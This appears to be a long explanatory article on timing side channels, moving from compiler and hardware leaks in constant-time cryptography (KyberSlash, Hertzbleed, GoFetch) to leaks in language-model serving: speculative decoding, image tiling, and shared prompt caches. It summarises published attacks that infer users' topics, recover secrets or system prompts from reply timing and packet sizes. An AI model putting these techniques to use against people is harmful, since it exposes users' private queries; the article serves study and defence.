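In LLVM, an early stage that simplifies arithmetic replaces the mask pattern with a general instruction meaning "select one of these two values". A later stage translates that instruction for the target processor. On x86-64, the usual processor type in PCs and servers, the result may be a conditional move, which picks a value without branching. On RISC-V and MIPS, it was sometimes a branch. This happened to HACL\*, a library whose source code is formally proven free of such leaks. The proof did not cover the code LLVM generated. ct-verif also examines programs before this later stage,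 and the argument that code generation preserves branches doesn't always hold.

Even a conditional move doesn't guarantee safety. LLVM's x86-64 code for BearSSL's modular exponentiation used one to choose between the addresses of two numbers and then loaded the number from the chosen address, so the memory access depended on a secret. Turning optimisation off reduced the number of problems but did not eliminate them, and newer compilers introduced more than older ones. Schneider and colleagues also found that some safe code became unsafe after a seemingly harmless edit, such as moving one line into its own function.

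The study did not include attempts to extract keys, and some of the leaks it found may be useless to an attacker. Many of the leaks involved less common processors or combinations that the libraries' developers don't officially support. But the study could not prove the absence of leaks, and it did not cover instructions with variable timing.

Developers now work around the problem with inline assembly, which the compiler leaves alone, but they must write it separately for each type of processor. In *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits proposes adding a function to LLVM that programmers can use to mark a selection as constant-time. The compiler would then have to keep the selection constant-time through every stage, using a conditional move where the processor has one and masks elsewhere. In early tests with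 the *Breaking Bad* team, the property survived at every optimisation level they tried, with little loss of speed for most operations.

Adoption has been slow. In November 2025, Friedman (2025) remained "generally skeptical of this approach" in *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*, a review of the proposed code. Reviewers were still commenting on the proposal in May 2026. LLVM's *Clang Release Notes* for version 23.1, from August 2026, do not list `__builtin_ct_select` among the new built-in functions, although developers were still working on the underlying instruction that month, according to an LLVM commit.

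### Secret-dependent division

KyberSlash refers to two flaws in software for Kyber, a key-agreement method meant to resist quantum computers. NIST has standardised a version of Kyber as ML-KEM. Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (*KyberSlash*, 2025) found the flaws in several implementations, including the official reference code.

The cause was division by a public constant, 3329. One of the affected lines, which the *KyberSlash* website reproduces, takes a secret-dependent number *t* between 0 and 3328 and computes

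$$\left\lfloor \frac{1024\,t + 1664}{3329} \right\rfloor$$

keeping only the last ten bits of the result. For *t* = 3, the processor divides 4,736 by 3329 and gets 1. For *t* = 3000, it divides 3,073,664 by 3329 and gets 923. Many processors take longer over a division with a larger result, so the time says something about *t*. The code had no secret-dependent branches or memory addresses. What failed was the assumption that every arithmetic instruction takes a fixed time.

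The danger also depended on the compiler. Compilers often replace division by a constant with a faster multiplication and shift, but at some settings and on some processors they produce a real division. *KyberSlash* describes attacks on a Raspberry Pi 2 and the Arm Cortex-M4, a processor for small devices, that recovered secret keys within minutes through one flaw and within a few hours through the other. Library maintainers patched the code quickly, typically by writing the multiplication and shift into the source.

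Almeida and colleagues gave division as an example of a variable-time instruction in 2016, years before KyberSlash. Their definition of constant-time code can rule out division on secret data, but a developer who checked only branches and memory addresses would have approved the code vulnerable to KyberSlash.

### A clock speed that depends on data

The time an instruction takes in seconds is its cycle count divided by the clock frequency. Constant-time programming controls only the cycle count. Modern processors adjust their frequency to stay within power and temperature limits, and their power consumption depends partly on the data they process.

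*Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) showed that a processor's power-dependent frequency scaling can turn a power leak into a timing leak. For example (with invented figures), a computation of 4 million cycles takes 1 millisecond at 4 GHz and about 1.026 milliseconds at 3.9 GHz. A remote attacker can therefore learn about power consumption from timing alone.

The Hertzbleed attack targeted SIKE, then a candidate for a post-quantum standard. The attackers chose inputs so that a correct guess about one bit of the key would set off thousands of operations with unusual power consumption, which lasted long enough to change the processor's frequency. This let them extract the whole key over a network, even though the code followed all the constant-time rules. Those rules assume that equal numbers of cycles take equal time, which is false when the frequency changes.

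According to the researchers' website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, Intel has acknowledged that all its processors vary their speed in this way, and AMD has listed several of its own. Neither company planned to fix this in the processor's internal software. Disabling frequency boost usually stops the leak, but the researchers advise against it because it makes the machine much slower. Cloudflare and Microsoft instead changed their SIKE software to reject the special inputs. This slowed decapsulation, the step that recovers the shared key, by 5 percent for Cloudflare and 11 percent for Microsoft.

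SIKE turned out to be insecure for unrelated reasons, so the Hertzbleed attack on it no longer matters much. Follow-up work in 2023 extended Hertzbleed to other cryptosystems, including ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme. Still, most constant-time code is probably safe from such attacks in practice, because an attacker needs a way to make one secret bit affect power consumption for long enough.

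### Memory that the processor fetches by itself

To save time, a processor's prefetcher predicts which memory the program will need next and loads it into the cache early. An ordinary prefetcher bases its predictions on the addresses the program has already used. Some newer processors have a data memory-dependent prefetcher (DMP), which also uses the contents of memory. If a value looks like an address, the DMP may load the data stored at that address.

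Constant-time code never uses secret data as an address, but a data memory-dependent prefetcher (DMP) can. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *GoFetch* (2024), exploited this on Apple's M1 processor. They chose inputs that would produce an address-like value mid-calculation only if their guess about some key bits was right, then used the cache to check whether the DMP had reacted. They extracted keys from OpenSSL's Diffie-Hellman code, an RSA library for Go, and implementations of Kyber and the signature scheme Dilithium. The attacker must run a program on the same machine as the victim, which limits the attack much more than Hertzbleed, which can be timed remotely.

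GoFetch disproved the assumption that only the program determines which addresses the processor uses. Changing the source or the compiler would not necessarily reveal the problem, because a developer must work out by hand whether an attacker could make an intermediate value resemble an address.

Arm's DIT (data-independent timing) and Intel's DOIT (data operand independent timing) are processor settings meant to restore the assumptions behind constant-time code. While the setting is on, a listed set of instructions should take the same time whatever values they process. The *GoFetch* website reports that DIT also disables the DMP on Apple's M3 but not on the M1 or M2. Intel's setting disables the DMP on its 13th-generation chips, where the DMP reacts in fewer circumstances and the attack failed anyway. The M1 and M2 have a separate switch, but macOS did not support it as of the site's April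 2024 update.

A library that turns on DIT is therefore protected from this prefetcher on one generation of a company's chips but not on the two before it. These modes also don't cover processor frequency, so they don't prevent Hertzbleed. The GoFetch paper recommends blinding as an extra defence for some algorithms.

### Post-quantum libraries and verified code

Developers are writing a lot of new code for the move to post-quantum cryptography, and they increasingly prove properties of it. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that formally verified ML-KEM code is now available in several programming ecosystems. It also warns that an implementation must not reveal, through errors, timing or logs, whether it rejected an incoming ciphertext. The TLS servers vulnerable to the Lucky Thirteen attack failed to meet a similar requirement.

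Code described as "verified" may be proven to give correct results without any proof about its timing. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes an experimental implementation of ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, for the library SymCrypt. An AI agent wrote the code in Rust, and the researchers proved that it follows the standard. Their theorem about signing establishes when the function succeeds but doesn't cover how long it takes.

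ML-DSA is a hard case for the definition because its signing time varies by design. The signer draws a random number, makes a candidate signature, discards it if it could reveal something about the key, and repeats until a candidate passes. According to *quantum-safe* (2026), a paper on a Python library, the time varies from one signature to the next but does not depend on the key. Under the definition of Almeida and colleagues, a designer can allow for this by declaring the number of attempts public. A developer who sees the signing time vary has to find out whether the variation comes only from the retries or also from a leak inside an attempt.

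## Generation speed that depends on the text

Engineers who run language models have recently been adding the kind of shortcut that cryptographers have spent three decades removing, one that makes running time depend on secrets. Large models are slow and expensive, and a server that does less work on easy text can answer more customers. The best-known shortcut is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a large one. Yu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging LLM inference on Google TPUs*, write that it dominates current efforts to speed up language models.

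### Drafting and checking

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) introduced speculative decoding in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) presented a similar method a few months later in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. Both methods rely on a language model's ability to check several tokens at once, as it does when processing a prompt during prefill, even though it generates them one at a time. Chen and colleagues observed that checking a short draft takes the large model about as long as generating a single token. This is because the chip spends much of each step fetching the model's parameters from memory, and it fetches them only once whether it processes one token or five.

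In a round with four drafted tokens, the small model first writes them one after another, which is quick because the model is small. The large model then processes all four in one pass and calculates what it would have written at each point. The server checks the draft from left to right and discards the first token that the large model rejects, along with everything after it. It then adds one token from the large model, either in place of the rejected token or, if the large model accepted all four, after the fourth. Each round therefore produces one to five tokens.

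Leviathan and colleagues' 2023 conference slides use a translation from Hebrew, "The president was Barack Obama", to illustrate why some text is faster to generate. Translating some of these words requires knowing Hebrew, but almost any model can guess "Obama" after "Barack". Suppose the small model continues from "Barack" with the four words "Obama who was born", and the large model would have ended the sentence after "Obama". The server keeps "Obama", discards the other three words and adds a full stop, so it gains two tokens from one check. If the small model's first word depends on the Hebrew and is wrong, the server gains only one token.

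A random test that compares the two models' probabilities determines whether a token is accepted. The test is designed so that the finished text follows the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone, so in principle speculative decoding changes only when the words arrive. Leviathan and colleagues reported that it made the T5-XXL model two to three times faster, and Chen and colleagues reported a speedup of 2 to 2.5 times on a model with 70 billion parameters. These are typical figures, and the speedup for a particular answer may be much larger or smaller.

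### How long 100 tokens take

If the small model drafts four tokens per round and each round takes 40 milliseconds, including drafting, the time to write 100 tokens depends on how many tokens the server gains per round.

| Tokens gained per check | Checks needed | Time for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the large model accepts every draft in full) | 20 | 0.8 seconds |
| 2 | 50 | 2 seconds |
| 1 (the large model rejects every draft at once) | 100 | 4 seconds |

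Generating the 100 tokens never takes longer than 4 seconds. As with square-and-multiply, this limit doesn't prevent a leak, because the time below it still depends on the data. Two answers of the same length can differ fivefold in generation time, depending on how predictable their wording is.

There is also a formula for the average case. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability α, independently of the others, and the small model drafts *k* tokens, the expected gain per check is

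$$\frac{1-\alpha^{k+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

With *k* = 4 and α = 0.9, the server gains about 4.1 tokens per check and writes 100 tokens in about one second. With α = 0.5, it gains about 1.9 and takes about two seconds. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026), a study of the method's performance, calls independence a simplifying assumption. In real text, easy and hard passages tend to cluster.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, measured the gain in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and found that it varied within a single answer, between requests and between kinds of task. One method they tested drafts by copying phrases already in the conversation instead of using a small model. On code-editing requests to a 70-billion-parameter model, with drafts of up to 20 tokens, it gained an average of about 1.1 tokens per step on some requests and 15 on others. It did best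 when the answer repeated much of the code in the prompt, so an unusually fast reply from such a system may mean that the model is mostly copying what the user sent.

With speculative decoding, generation speed also depends on the language of the text. On a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) reports a 13 percent gap in average acceptance rate between the fastest and slowest languages, with Japanese the slowest. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) reports acceptance rates so low for some languages that the method would barely speed up generation. Both papers treat the gap as a problem of unequal service, but it could also give an eavesdropper some information about which language a customer is using.

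An observer can't infer the acceptance rate directly from timing, because the time per check also depends on the server's load, which the observer usually doesn't know. Liu and colleagues found that one version of the method made an 8-billion-parameter model 1.73 times faster when the server handled one request at a time, but only 1.21 times faster when it handled 128 together.

### Speed-ups that do not depend on the input

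Some efficiency techniques, such as quantisation and distillation, don't create this problem. Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which reduces the memory and arithmetic for every token by the same amount. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the provider runs the small model instead. Both techniques speed up answers about chemotherapy and gardening by the same proportion, so the speed-up adds no information about which topic the customer asked about.

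Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, sorted the efficiency techniques of the time by whether their speed depends on the text. They listed distillation, quantisation and FlashAttention, which uses the chip's memory more efficiently, as safe. The input-dependent techniques included speculative decoding and its many variants, and Mixture of Depths, in which the model skips some of its layers for tokens it classifies as easy. Five of the input-dependent techniques had public code, and all five proved vulnerable in tests. Carlini and Nasr judged the rest vulnerable from the techniques' descriptions.

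Engineers turned to input-dependent techniques because improving every input equally had become increasingly difficult. These techniques lower the average generation time but not necessarily the maximum. *Speedbumps* (2026) investigates how attackers can exploit the gap between the two, slowing a service for everyone by sending it text that the small model predicts badly. An eavesdropper only needs to notice which answers were already fast.

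### What Carlini and Nasr learned from the timing

Carlini and Nasr, both then at Google DeepMind, began with open-source models on their own server. They simulated a user on another machine with an encrypted connection and recorded only when each packet arrived. In the first experiment, the user sent one of two known messages, one asking for numbers in order and the other for random numbers. The answers to the first are much more predictable. A simple statistical classifier trained on 100 earlier queries could almost always tell which message the user had sent, with all five techniques. The researchers limited the answers to 150 tokens so that length could not reveal the message.

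The second experiment tested whether the classifier could identify a conversation's topic, since eavesdroppers rarely know that a message is one of two exact sentences. The simulated user either described symptoms and asked for medical advice or asked for help with a programming task, and ChatGPT wrote the user's side of the conversation for up to eight further rounds. The classifier, trained on other conversations, distinguished medical from coding conversations with 89.5 to 99.8 percent accuracy, depending on the technique. Longer conversations were easier to classify. The results for different techniques are not directly comparable because several techniques required a different underlying model.

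This was still a closed-world test with only two topics, so a random guess would be right half the time. A real user may ask about something else, such as a divorce or a recipe, and the classifier would have to label it as medicine or programming.

To find out whether OpenAI used input-dependent techniques, Carlini and Nasr then sent GPT-4 easy requests, such as counting, and hard ones, such as writing a program, and timed the first 100 tokens of each answer. The June 2023 release took the same time on both. A preview of GPT-4 Turbo from January 2024 was about 10 percent faster on the easy requests, and the official GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 was twice as fast on them. They could not see which technique OpenAI had adopted, but their test shows that the timing came to depend on the text within a year, as the price of a query fell. Each release was also easier to attack than the one before.

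On GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable of the OpenAI models they tried, the researchers could tell the ordered numbers from the random ones with 94.7 percent accuracy. On Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, accuracy was at first only 60 percent. Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, so the gaps between packets didn't match the gaps between tokens. The researchers corrected for this by using each packet's size to work out how many tokens it held, and accuracy rose to 100 percent.

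The test closest to ordinary use was on the ChatGPT website. The researchers automated a browser and asked 40 medical and programming questions, 20 times each. Their classifier identified the topic from a single reply with 79 percent accuracy for GPT-4 and 82 percent for GPT-4o. They also requested short stories in ten languages. The classifier identified the language 49 percent of the time for GPT-4 and 48 percent for GPT-4o, compared with 10 percent for a random guess. It did particularly well on German, Russian and Chinese.

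The website results depend on packet sizes as well as delays. The simple classifier from the earlier experiments scored below 30 percent, so the researchers switched to a neural network that used both. Packet size alone probably reveals something about language, since computers usually need more bytes for a Russian or Chinese character than for an English letter. The researchers ruled out total reply length as an explanation by using only the first 400 packets of each reply.

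An attacker also has to keep the measurements up to date. Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers on one day and tested them over the following month. Accuracy declined gradually on GPT-4 Turbo and hardly changed on two Claude 3 models. On GPT-3.5 it stayed high for about a month and then fell suddenly to chance, which suggests that OpenAI had changed how it served the model. Frequent server updates therefore make old measurements useless, but a determined attacker can collect new ones. Training the GPT-3.5 classifier took 500 queries.

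Carlini and Nasr told OpenAI about their results in January 2024 and Anthropic in April, and proposed that providers send tokens at a constant rate.

### Recovering a secret from the prompt

A more powerful attacker can affect what the user sends. Carlini and Nasr considered a malicious company whose product passes a user's text to somebody else's model. In their experiments, the attacker could add text to a prompt that contained a secret and have the prompt sent many times, but could observe only the timing of the encrypted replies.

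On the open-source systems, the timing of 100 replies always identified a secret prompt that was one of 1,000 known candidates. Carlini and Nasr also tried a harder case, in which the prompt contained a secret number between 1 and 1,000 and the server used speculative decoding. The secret could affect whether the small draft model and the large model agreed, and a disagreement delayed the next token. With a 7-billion-parameter large model and a 2-billion-parameter draft model, the timing difference produced by the best added text identified a digit correctly in 97.2 percent of trials. With a 70-billion-parameter large model and a 7-billion-parameter draft model, the figure was 99.3 percent. The attack sometimes missed a digit, but it left far fewer numbers to try.

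The paper's abstract mentions phone numbers and credit card numbers, which are much longer than the numbers in this experiment. The setting also favoured the attacker, who could practise on the same models and repeat queries freely.

The researchers then gave themselves full access to the models' internals and searched for better text automatically, using gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output. This worked when the attacker only had to distinguish between a few known prompts. It failed to recover the secret number, although they had expected it to succeed because their earlier experiment had found suitable text. They concluded that the search methods of the time were too weak, so the failure is poor evidence that the systems were safe.

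### Counting tokens instead of measuring time

An eavesdropper may not need a precise clock to learn how many drafted tokens the large model accepted. If the server sends all the tokens from one check in one packet, a check that yields five tokens makes a bigger packet than a check that yields one. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used this difference to identify users' questions. Their signal is the number of tokens per step. That number also affects elapsed time, but time is a noisier signal because a congested network delays packets without changing how many tokens the large model accepted.

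One experiment used a hypothetical medical chatbot that answers a limited set of questions, in this case 50 about diseases. An observer first sends each question to the same system up to 30 times and records the sequence of packet sizes. A classifier trained on these recordings then predicts which question an unknown user asked. Random guessing would be right 2 percent of the time.

Wei and colleagues tested four drafting methods. The results depend on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a low temperature, the model gives much the same answer each time it is asked the same question, so the pattern of accepted tokens also repeats.

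| Method | Source of the drafts | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of past conversations | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Phrases saved during generation | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | Extra layers attached to the large model | 77.6% | 24% |

The EAGLE figures come from a rented server more than 1,500 miles from the user, where the researchers also compared packet sizes with timing. At the lower temperature, the classifier identified 14.4 percent of the questions from arrival times alone and 77.6 percent from packet sizes. When the researchers added random delays to imitate a busy server, accuracy from timing fell to 6.4 percent. They report that accuracy from sizes was unaffected, as one would expect, since the simulated load changed only the delays.

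Timing looks weak in this comparison, but the test differs from Carlini and Nasr's experiments. Picking one question out of 50 is much harder than choosing between two topics, and 14.4 percent is still about seven times better than chance. The size data also depended partly on timing, because the server sent each token in its own packet and the researchers reconstructed the steps by adding the sizes of packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other.

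The high accuracies also depend on the observer having the exact wording of every question. When the test questions were paraphrases of the training questions, accuracy fell to at most 18.8 percent for LADE, 20 percent for BiLD and 40 percent for REST. In a looser test, the observer trained on a separate list of common diseases, and a guess counted as correct if the guessed disease had similar symptoms to the actual one. The classifier was right in 23 to 36 percent of cases, against 6 percent for a random choice from the list. Such an observer would often be wrong about a particular patient, but could learn something about many patients at once.

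REST has a second leak, to ordinary users of the service. It drafts by looking up matching text in a store of documents or earlier conversations. If several tokens arrive together, the drafted ones must have come from the store, so a user can collect its contents by watching which tokens arrive together. Wei and colleagues recovered about 200,000 different sequences in three hours from a store of 120,000 conversations. The simplest protection is to put only public data in the store.

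Hiding the number of tokens takes more bandwidth. Padding each token to the same length does not hide it, because five padded tokens still take more space than one. Wei and colleagues padded whole packets to 1,024 bytes, which cut the classifier's accuracy to between 2 and 4 percent. The text in each packet grew by a factor of 230, but real traffic would grow by less because services also send formatting that this figure leaves out. Adding a random amount of padding, up to 48 bytes, made the text five to nine times larger. The classifier's accuracy then fell almost to chance for LADE and BiLD, but it still identified 27 percent of the questions with REST.

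The alternative is to collect the tokens from several checks and send them together. When the researchers combined 20 checks, accuracy fell from 65 to 9.2 percent for LADE and from 49.2 to 11.2 percent for BiLD, but only from 100 to 52 percent for REST. Users would see the answer appear in larger, less frequent pieces. The researchers also suggested spreading the tokens from one check over several packets and holding back any surplus, which could delay the answer.

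### Evidence from 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models that Carlini and Nasr tested, and no published study seems to have repeated the comparison of easy and hard requests on the commercial models of 2026. *Speedbumps*, from October 2026, still relies on Carlini and Nasr and on Wei and colleagues to explain how speculative decoding leaks information. These earlier measurements show that the leak existed in widely used services, but its size today depends on what providers have changed since, which users cannot easily find out. The most extensive recent test of commercial models, *Whisper Leak* (2025), detected topics from packet sizes and timing together, so it doesn't show how much generation speed reveals by itself.

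Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, report a larger but more artificial set of measurements. They sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten open models and recorded the encrypted traffic. The prompts fell into six categories, including summarisation, writing code and mathematics. For the same model, some categories had longer gaps between packets than others. A classifier that used 168 features of the traffic, including sizes and delays, identified the category with 76.7 percent accuracy on average, compared with about 17 percent for a random guess.

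The result supports the general claim that the subject of a request affects the traffic, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that their timing data cannot separate the time to generate a token from delays in serving it and packing it for the network. The models were also small and ran on the researchers' own hardware, without the requests from other customers that a commercial server has to handle. With only ten prompts in each category, it is hard to tell how well the classifier would do on new questions.

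### The shape of an image

Running a model on one's own computer removes the network eavesdropper, but the running time may still depend on the input. *Shape and Substance* (Hadad and Guri, 2026) studies vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The attacker is another program on the same computer, with no special privileges and no access to the model's memory.

Older models of this kind, such as LLaVA 1.5, shrink or pad every image to the same square. Newer ones, such as LLaVA-NeXT, keep more detail by cutting the image into a grid that suits its shape, and they also process a small copy of the whole picture. An image with an *m* × *n* grid therefore becomes

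$$N = m \times n + 1$$

pieces. A portrait photograph with a 1 × 2 grid becomes three pieces, and a square image with a 2 × 2 grid becomes five. More pieces mean more work, whatever the picture shows.

On a desktop computer with an Intel processor, LLaVA-NeXT took about 110 seconds to process a square image and about 48 seconds for an oblong one. In tests with 250 images of each shape, the times did not overlap, so the attacker could always tell the two shapes apart. Any program that can monitor processor load could detect a gap of a minute. The older LLaVA 1.5 took nearly the same time for every shape. Qwen2-VL, another newer model, took about 60 percent longer on square images, which suggests that the difference comes from how the newer models divide images and not from a fault in one program.

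An attacker could infer the shape of an image from timing, but almost nothing else about it. Among square images, the average time ranged from 107.4 seconds for random noise to 110.5 seconds for simulated X-rays, a difference of less than 3 percent, which Hadad and Guri considered too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. To separate dense images from sparse ones, they also had to measure the processor's cache activity. That signal disappeared on an AMD processor with a larger cache, but the timing difference between shapes remained on both machines. Whether shape matters to a user depends on what else the attacker knows. For example, an attacker who knows that a clinic's scans are square and its letters are oblong could tell which of the two a doctor has just opened.

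A program could hide an image's shape by giving every image the maximum five pieces of work. On the Intel machine, a portrait image would then take 111 seconds instead of 49. Hadad and Guri suggest offering a privacy mode that needs less computation, in which the model goes back to shrinking every image to one fixed size and loses some of the detail.

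## Prompt caches shared between users

A cache shared by several customers can leak one customer's information to another, who needs only an account, whereas exploiting speculative decoding requires recording the customer's connection. Cryptographers ran into the same problem with shared caches in the mid-2000s with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used modern cipher.

Fast AES software of the time looked up precomputed values in tables in memory. In the first round of encryption, each table position the program reads is one byte of the message XORed with one byte of the key. If the message byte is 60 and the program reads position 143, the key byte must be 60 XOR 143 = 179. The processor keeps recently used memory in a small, fast cache, so a lookup is quicker if the program has recently read that part of the table. The running time therefore depends on the positions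 read, and so on the key. An attacker usually learns only which group of 16 entries the program read from, which gives the first four bits of the key byte.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites two attacks on encryption as precedents for leaks in language-model services. In 2005, Daniel Bernstein recovered an AES key by timing a server's replies over a network. A year later, Dag Arne Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer recovered keys with an ordinary program running on the same machine as the victim. The program could not read the victim's memory, but it could detect which parts of the shared cache the encryption had used. In one test, 65 milliseconds of measurements were enough to recover the key to an encrypted disk.

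In the second attack, the victim's work changes what the cache holds, which changes how fast the attacker's own program runs, even though the victim sends the attacker nothing. Cryptographers can fix AES by writing it so that the table positions it reads do not depend on secret data. A prompt cache cannot be fixed this way, because it uses the private text of the prompt to look up stored work.

### How a prompt cache works

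The keys and values that a model computes for a token during prefill depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 3,800 tokens, the server can compute the keys and values for those tokens once and use them for both prompts.

The match must be exact and start at the first token. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a server that has stored "The quick brown fox jumps" can reuse its work on the first four words for "The quick brown fox runs", but nothing for "A quick brown fox jumps". The serving program vLLM stores the work in blocks of 16 tokens and reuses them up to the first block that doesn't match. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that providers say they keep the blocks for between five minutes and 24 hours.

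Suppose a server processes 10,000 prompt tokens a second, so a prompt of 4,000 tokens takes 0.4 seconds. If 3,800 of those tokens are cached, the server processes only the remaining 200, which takes 0.02 seconds. The customer receives the first token 0.38 seconds sooner, and the rest of the answer arrives at the usual pace. The Marvin attack on RSA, by comparison, relied on differences of about 60 nanoseconds or less.

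A shorter match is much harder to detect. At the same speed, a single block of 16 tokens saves 1.6 milliseconds, which ordinary variation in network delay can hide. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas and Guarnieri (2026) measured the timing gap on their own server. The gap grew with the length of the shared opening and the size of the model, and there was almost no gap with a model of half a billion parameters. It also shrank as the server got busier, because requests then spent most of their time waiting in the queue.

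A hit shows that someone in the group sharing the cache, possibly the tester, recently sent a prompt with the same opening. It does not show who sent the prompt or what came after the opening. The sender may not have written the opening, since an application can add its own instructions to every prompt. A miss is even less informative, because the server may have deleted the entry, or the request may have gone to a different server with its own cache.

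Knowing that somebody sent a particular text can still be valuable. Sun, Cai and colleagues point out in *KeyPooling* (2026) that a hit on a supposedly leaked system prompt is evidence that the leak is genuine. In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), Song, Pang and colleagues give the example of a law firm that uploads documents about a merger. A competitor who holds the same documents could find out that somebody is working on the deal. A hit reveals more about each user when fewer users share the cache.

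### Recovering prompts in the laboratory

Song and colleagues set out to show that a cache could reveal text the attacker did not already have. They ran the open-source server SGLang on their own hardware and attacked a chatbot's system prompt over a local network.

With ten measurements per token, the test recognised 99 percent of cached tokens and wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of uncached ones. With one measurement, it recognised 88 percent and wrongly flagged 10 percent. The full attack needed an average of 111 queries per recovered token and seldom recovered more than the beginning of a prompt. On the more successful half of 200 target prompts, it recovered 11.6 tokens on average and at most 81.

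The setting favoured the attacker because there was no internet delay and the target prompts came from the same synthetic collection that the researchers had used to train the model that guessed the text. Song and colleagues blamed the short recoveries mainly on this guessing model, so a better one might recover more. Gu and colleagues considered attacks of this kind unlikely to threaten real services yet. They tried to extract prompts from commercial services and could not do so in practice, because one wrong token makes the rest of the recovery fail and because testing a guess puts it into the cache. They did not rule out that others could succeed, especially where the text follows a known template with a few private details.

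Song and colleagues also studied semantic caches, which store finished answers and return them to anyone who asks a sufficiently similar question. A hit takes milliseconds and a miss can take seconds, so an attacker can easily tell them apart even over a slow connection. In a simulation, the researchers tried to find out whether a user had asked about a particular person with a particular medical condition. They detected 81 percent of such requests with one probe and 95 percent with five. With one probe, they also wrongly flagged 12 percent of requests that named the same person with a different condition, so an attacker would sometimes attribute the wrong illness to someone.

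In the experiment closest to ordinary use, Song and colleagues built a document-summarising application on the commercial service of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The application sent every user's documents through the developer's single DeepSeek account, as is common. By timing the replies, one user could tell which of 200 known documents another user had uploaded, with 89 percent accuracy and 5 percent false alarms. The documents were long (12,000 to 24,000 tokens), and the attacker needed a copy of each one.

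Song and colleagues reported the leaks in September 2024. SGLang's developers responded positively, and Song's group began working with them on a fix. The group noted that by late December the timing difference they had seen at OpenAI was no longer stable, although OpenAI's replies indicated that its cache was still working.

### Testing commercial services

Song and colleagues also checked 11 commercial services for faster replies to repeated requests, and found them at seven. Faster replies show that a service has a cache, but not whether its customers share it. Gu and colleagues designed a test for sharing and applied it to 17 providers in September and October 2024.

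The researchers timed two groups of 250 replies. For the first group, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95 percent from a second account. For the second group, they sent an entirely new prompt. If the two accounts share no cache, both groups should have the same range of response times.

The researchers compared the groups with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every duration, the test compares the share of replies in each group that arrived within that time, and it reports the largest gap. If 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second arrived within half a second, the gap is at least 0.6. When there is no real difference between two groups of 250, the chance of a gap of *D* or more in the expected direction is approximately

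$$p \approx e^{-250D^2}$$

Gu and colleagues reported a cache only if *p* was below one in 100 million, and they used a stricter threshold when they ran several tests. A gap of about 0.28 between the cumulative distributions of response times is enough to meet the one-in-100-million threshold. They tested first within one account, then between two users in the same organisation, and finally between unrelated accounts.

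Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers, and sharing between unrelated customers at 7: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, they found sharing between unrelated customers only for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku each shared a cache only within an organisation. Gu and colleagues did not count this as a vulnerability because both companies had documented it.

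The strict threshold makes a false alarm very unlikely, but the test can miss a cache. Gu and colleagues found no timing difference at DeepSeek, even though its replies included the number of tokens read from its cache. Song and colleagues did find a difference there, possibly because their documents were several times longer.

The test also showed that OpenAI's embedding model processes each token without using the tokens after it. A server could not otherwise reuse work for prompts with the same opening and different endings. Not all embedding models work this way, and OpenAI had not published which kind it used. Separating customers' caches would not hide this design, because a customer can run the test within a single account.

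Gu and colleagues told the providers about their results in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the embedding model before the paper came out.

### Customers behind one account

A provider that separates its customers' caches has to decide who counts as a customer. Many people reach language models through a gateway, a company that offers models from several providers through one service. OpenRouter, a large gateway, normally sends its users' requests to each provider under its own account, so the provider sees a single customer.

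In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested whether this brings back the sharing that providers had ended. He called each of three providers directly, through OpenRouter, and through OpenRouter with his own provider keys. He tested each route with one account and with two, for a total of 18 configurations. The table gives the two-account results, from tests in November and December 2025.

| Provider | Called directly | Through OpenRouter | Through OpenRouter with users' own keys |
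|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | 100% of the replies that gave a count of cached tokens showed a hit | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | 4.8% of replies showed a hit | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Replies about 42 milliseconds faster on average | No sharing detected |

Only the Fireworks result depends on timing. At the other two, each reply included the number of tokens read from the cache, so evening out the delays would not have closed the leak. The OpenAI result is the weakest. Fahey's rule for detecting a cache from these counts required hits in more than half of the replies, and only 4.8 percent had them. But the prompts were long strings of random letters that nobody else would have sent, so even a few hits mean that the accounts sometimes shared a cache.

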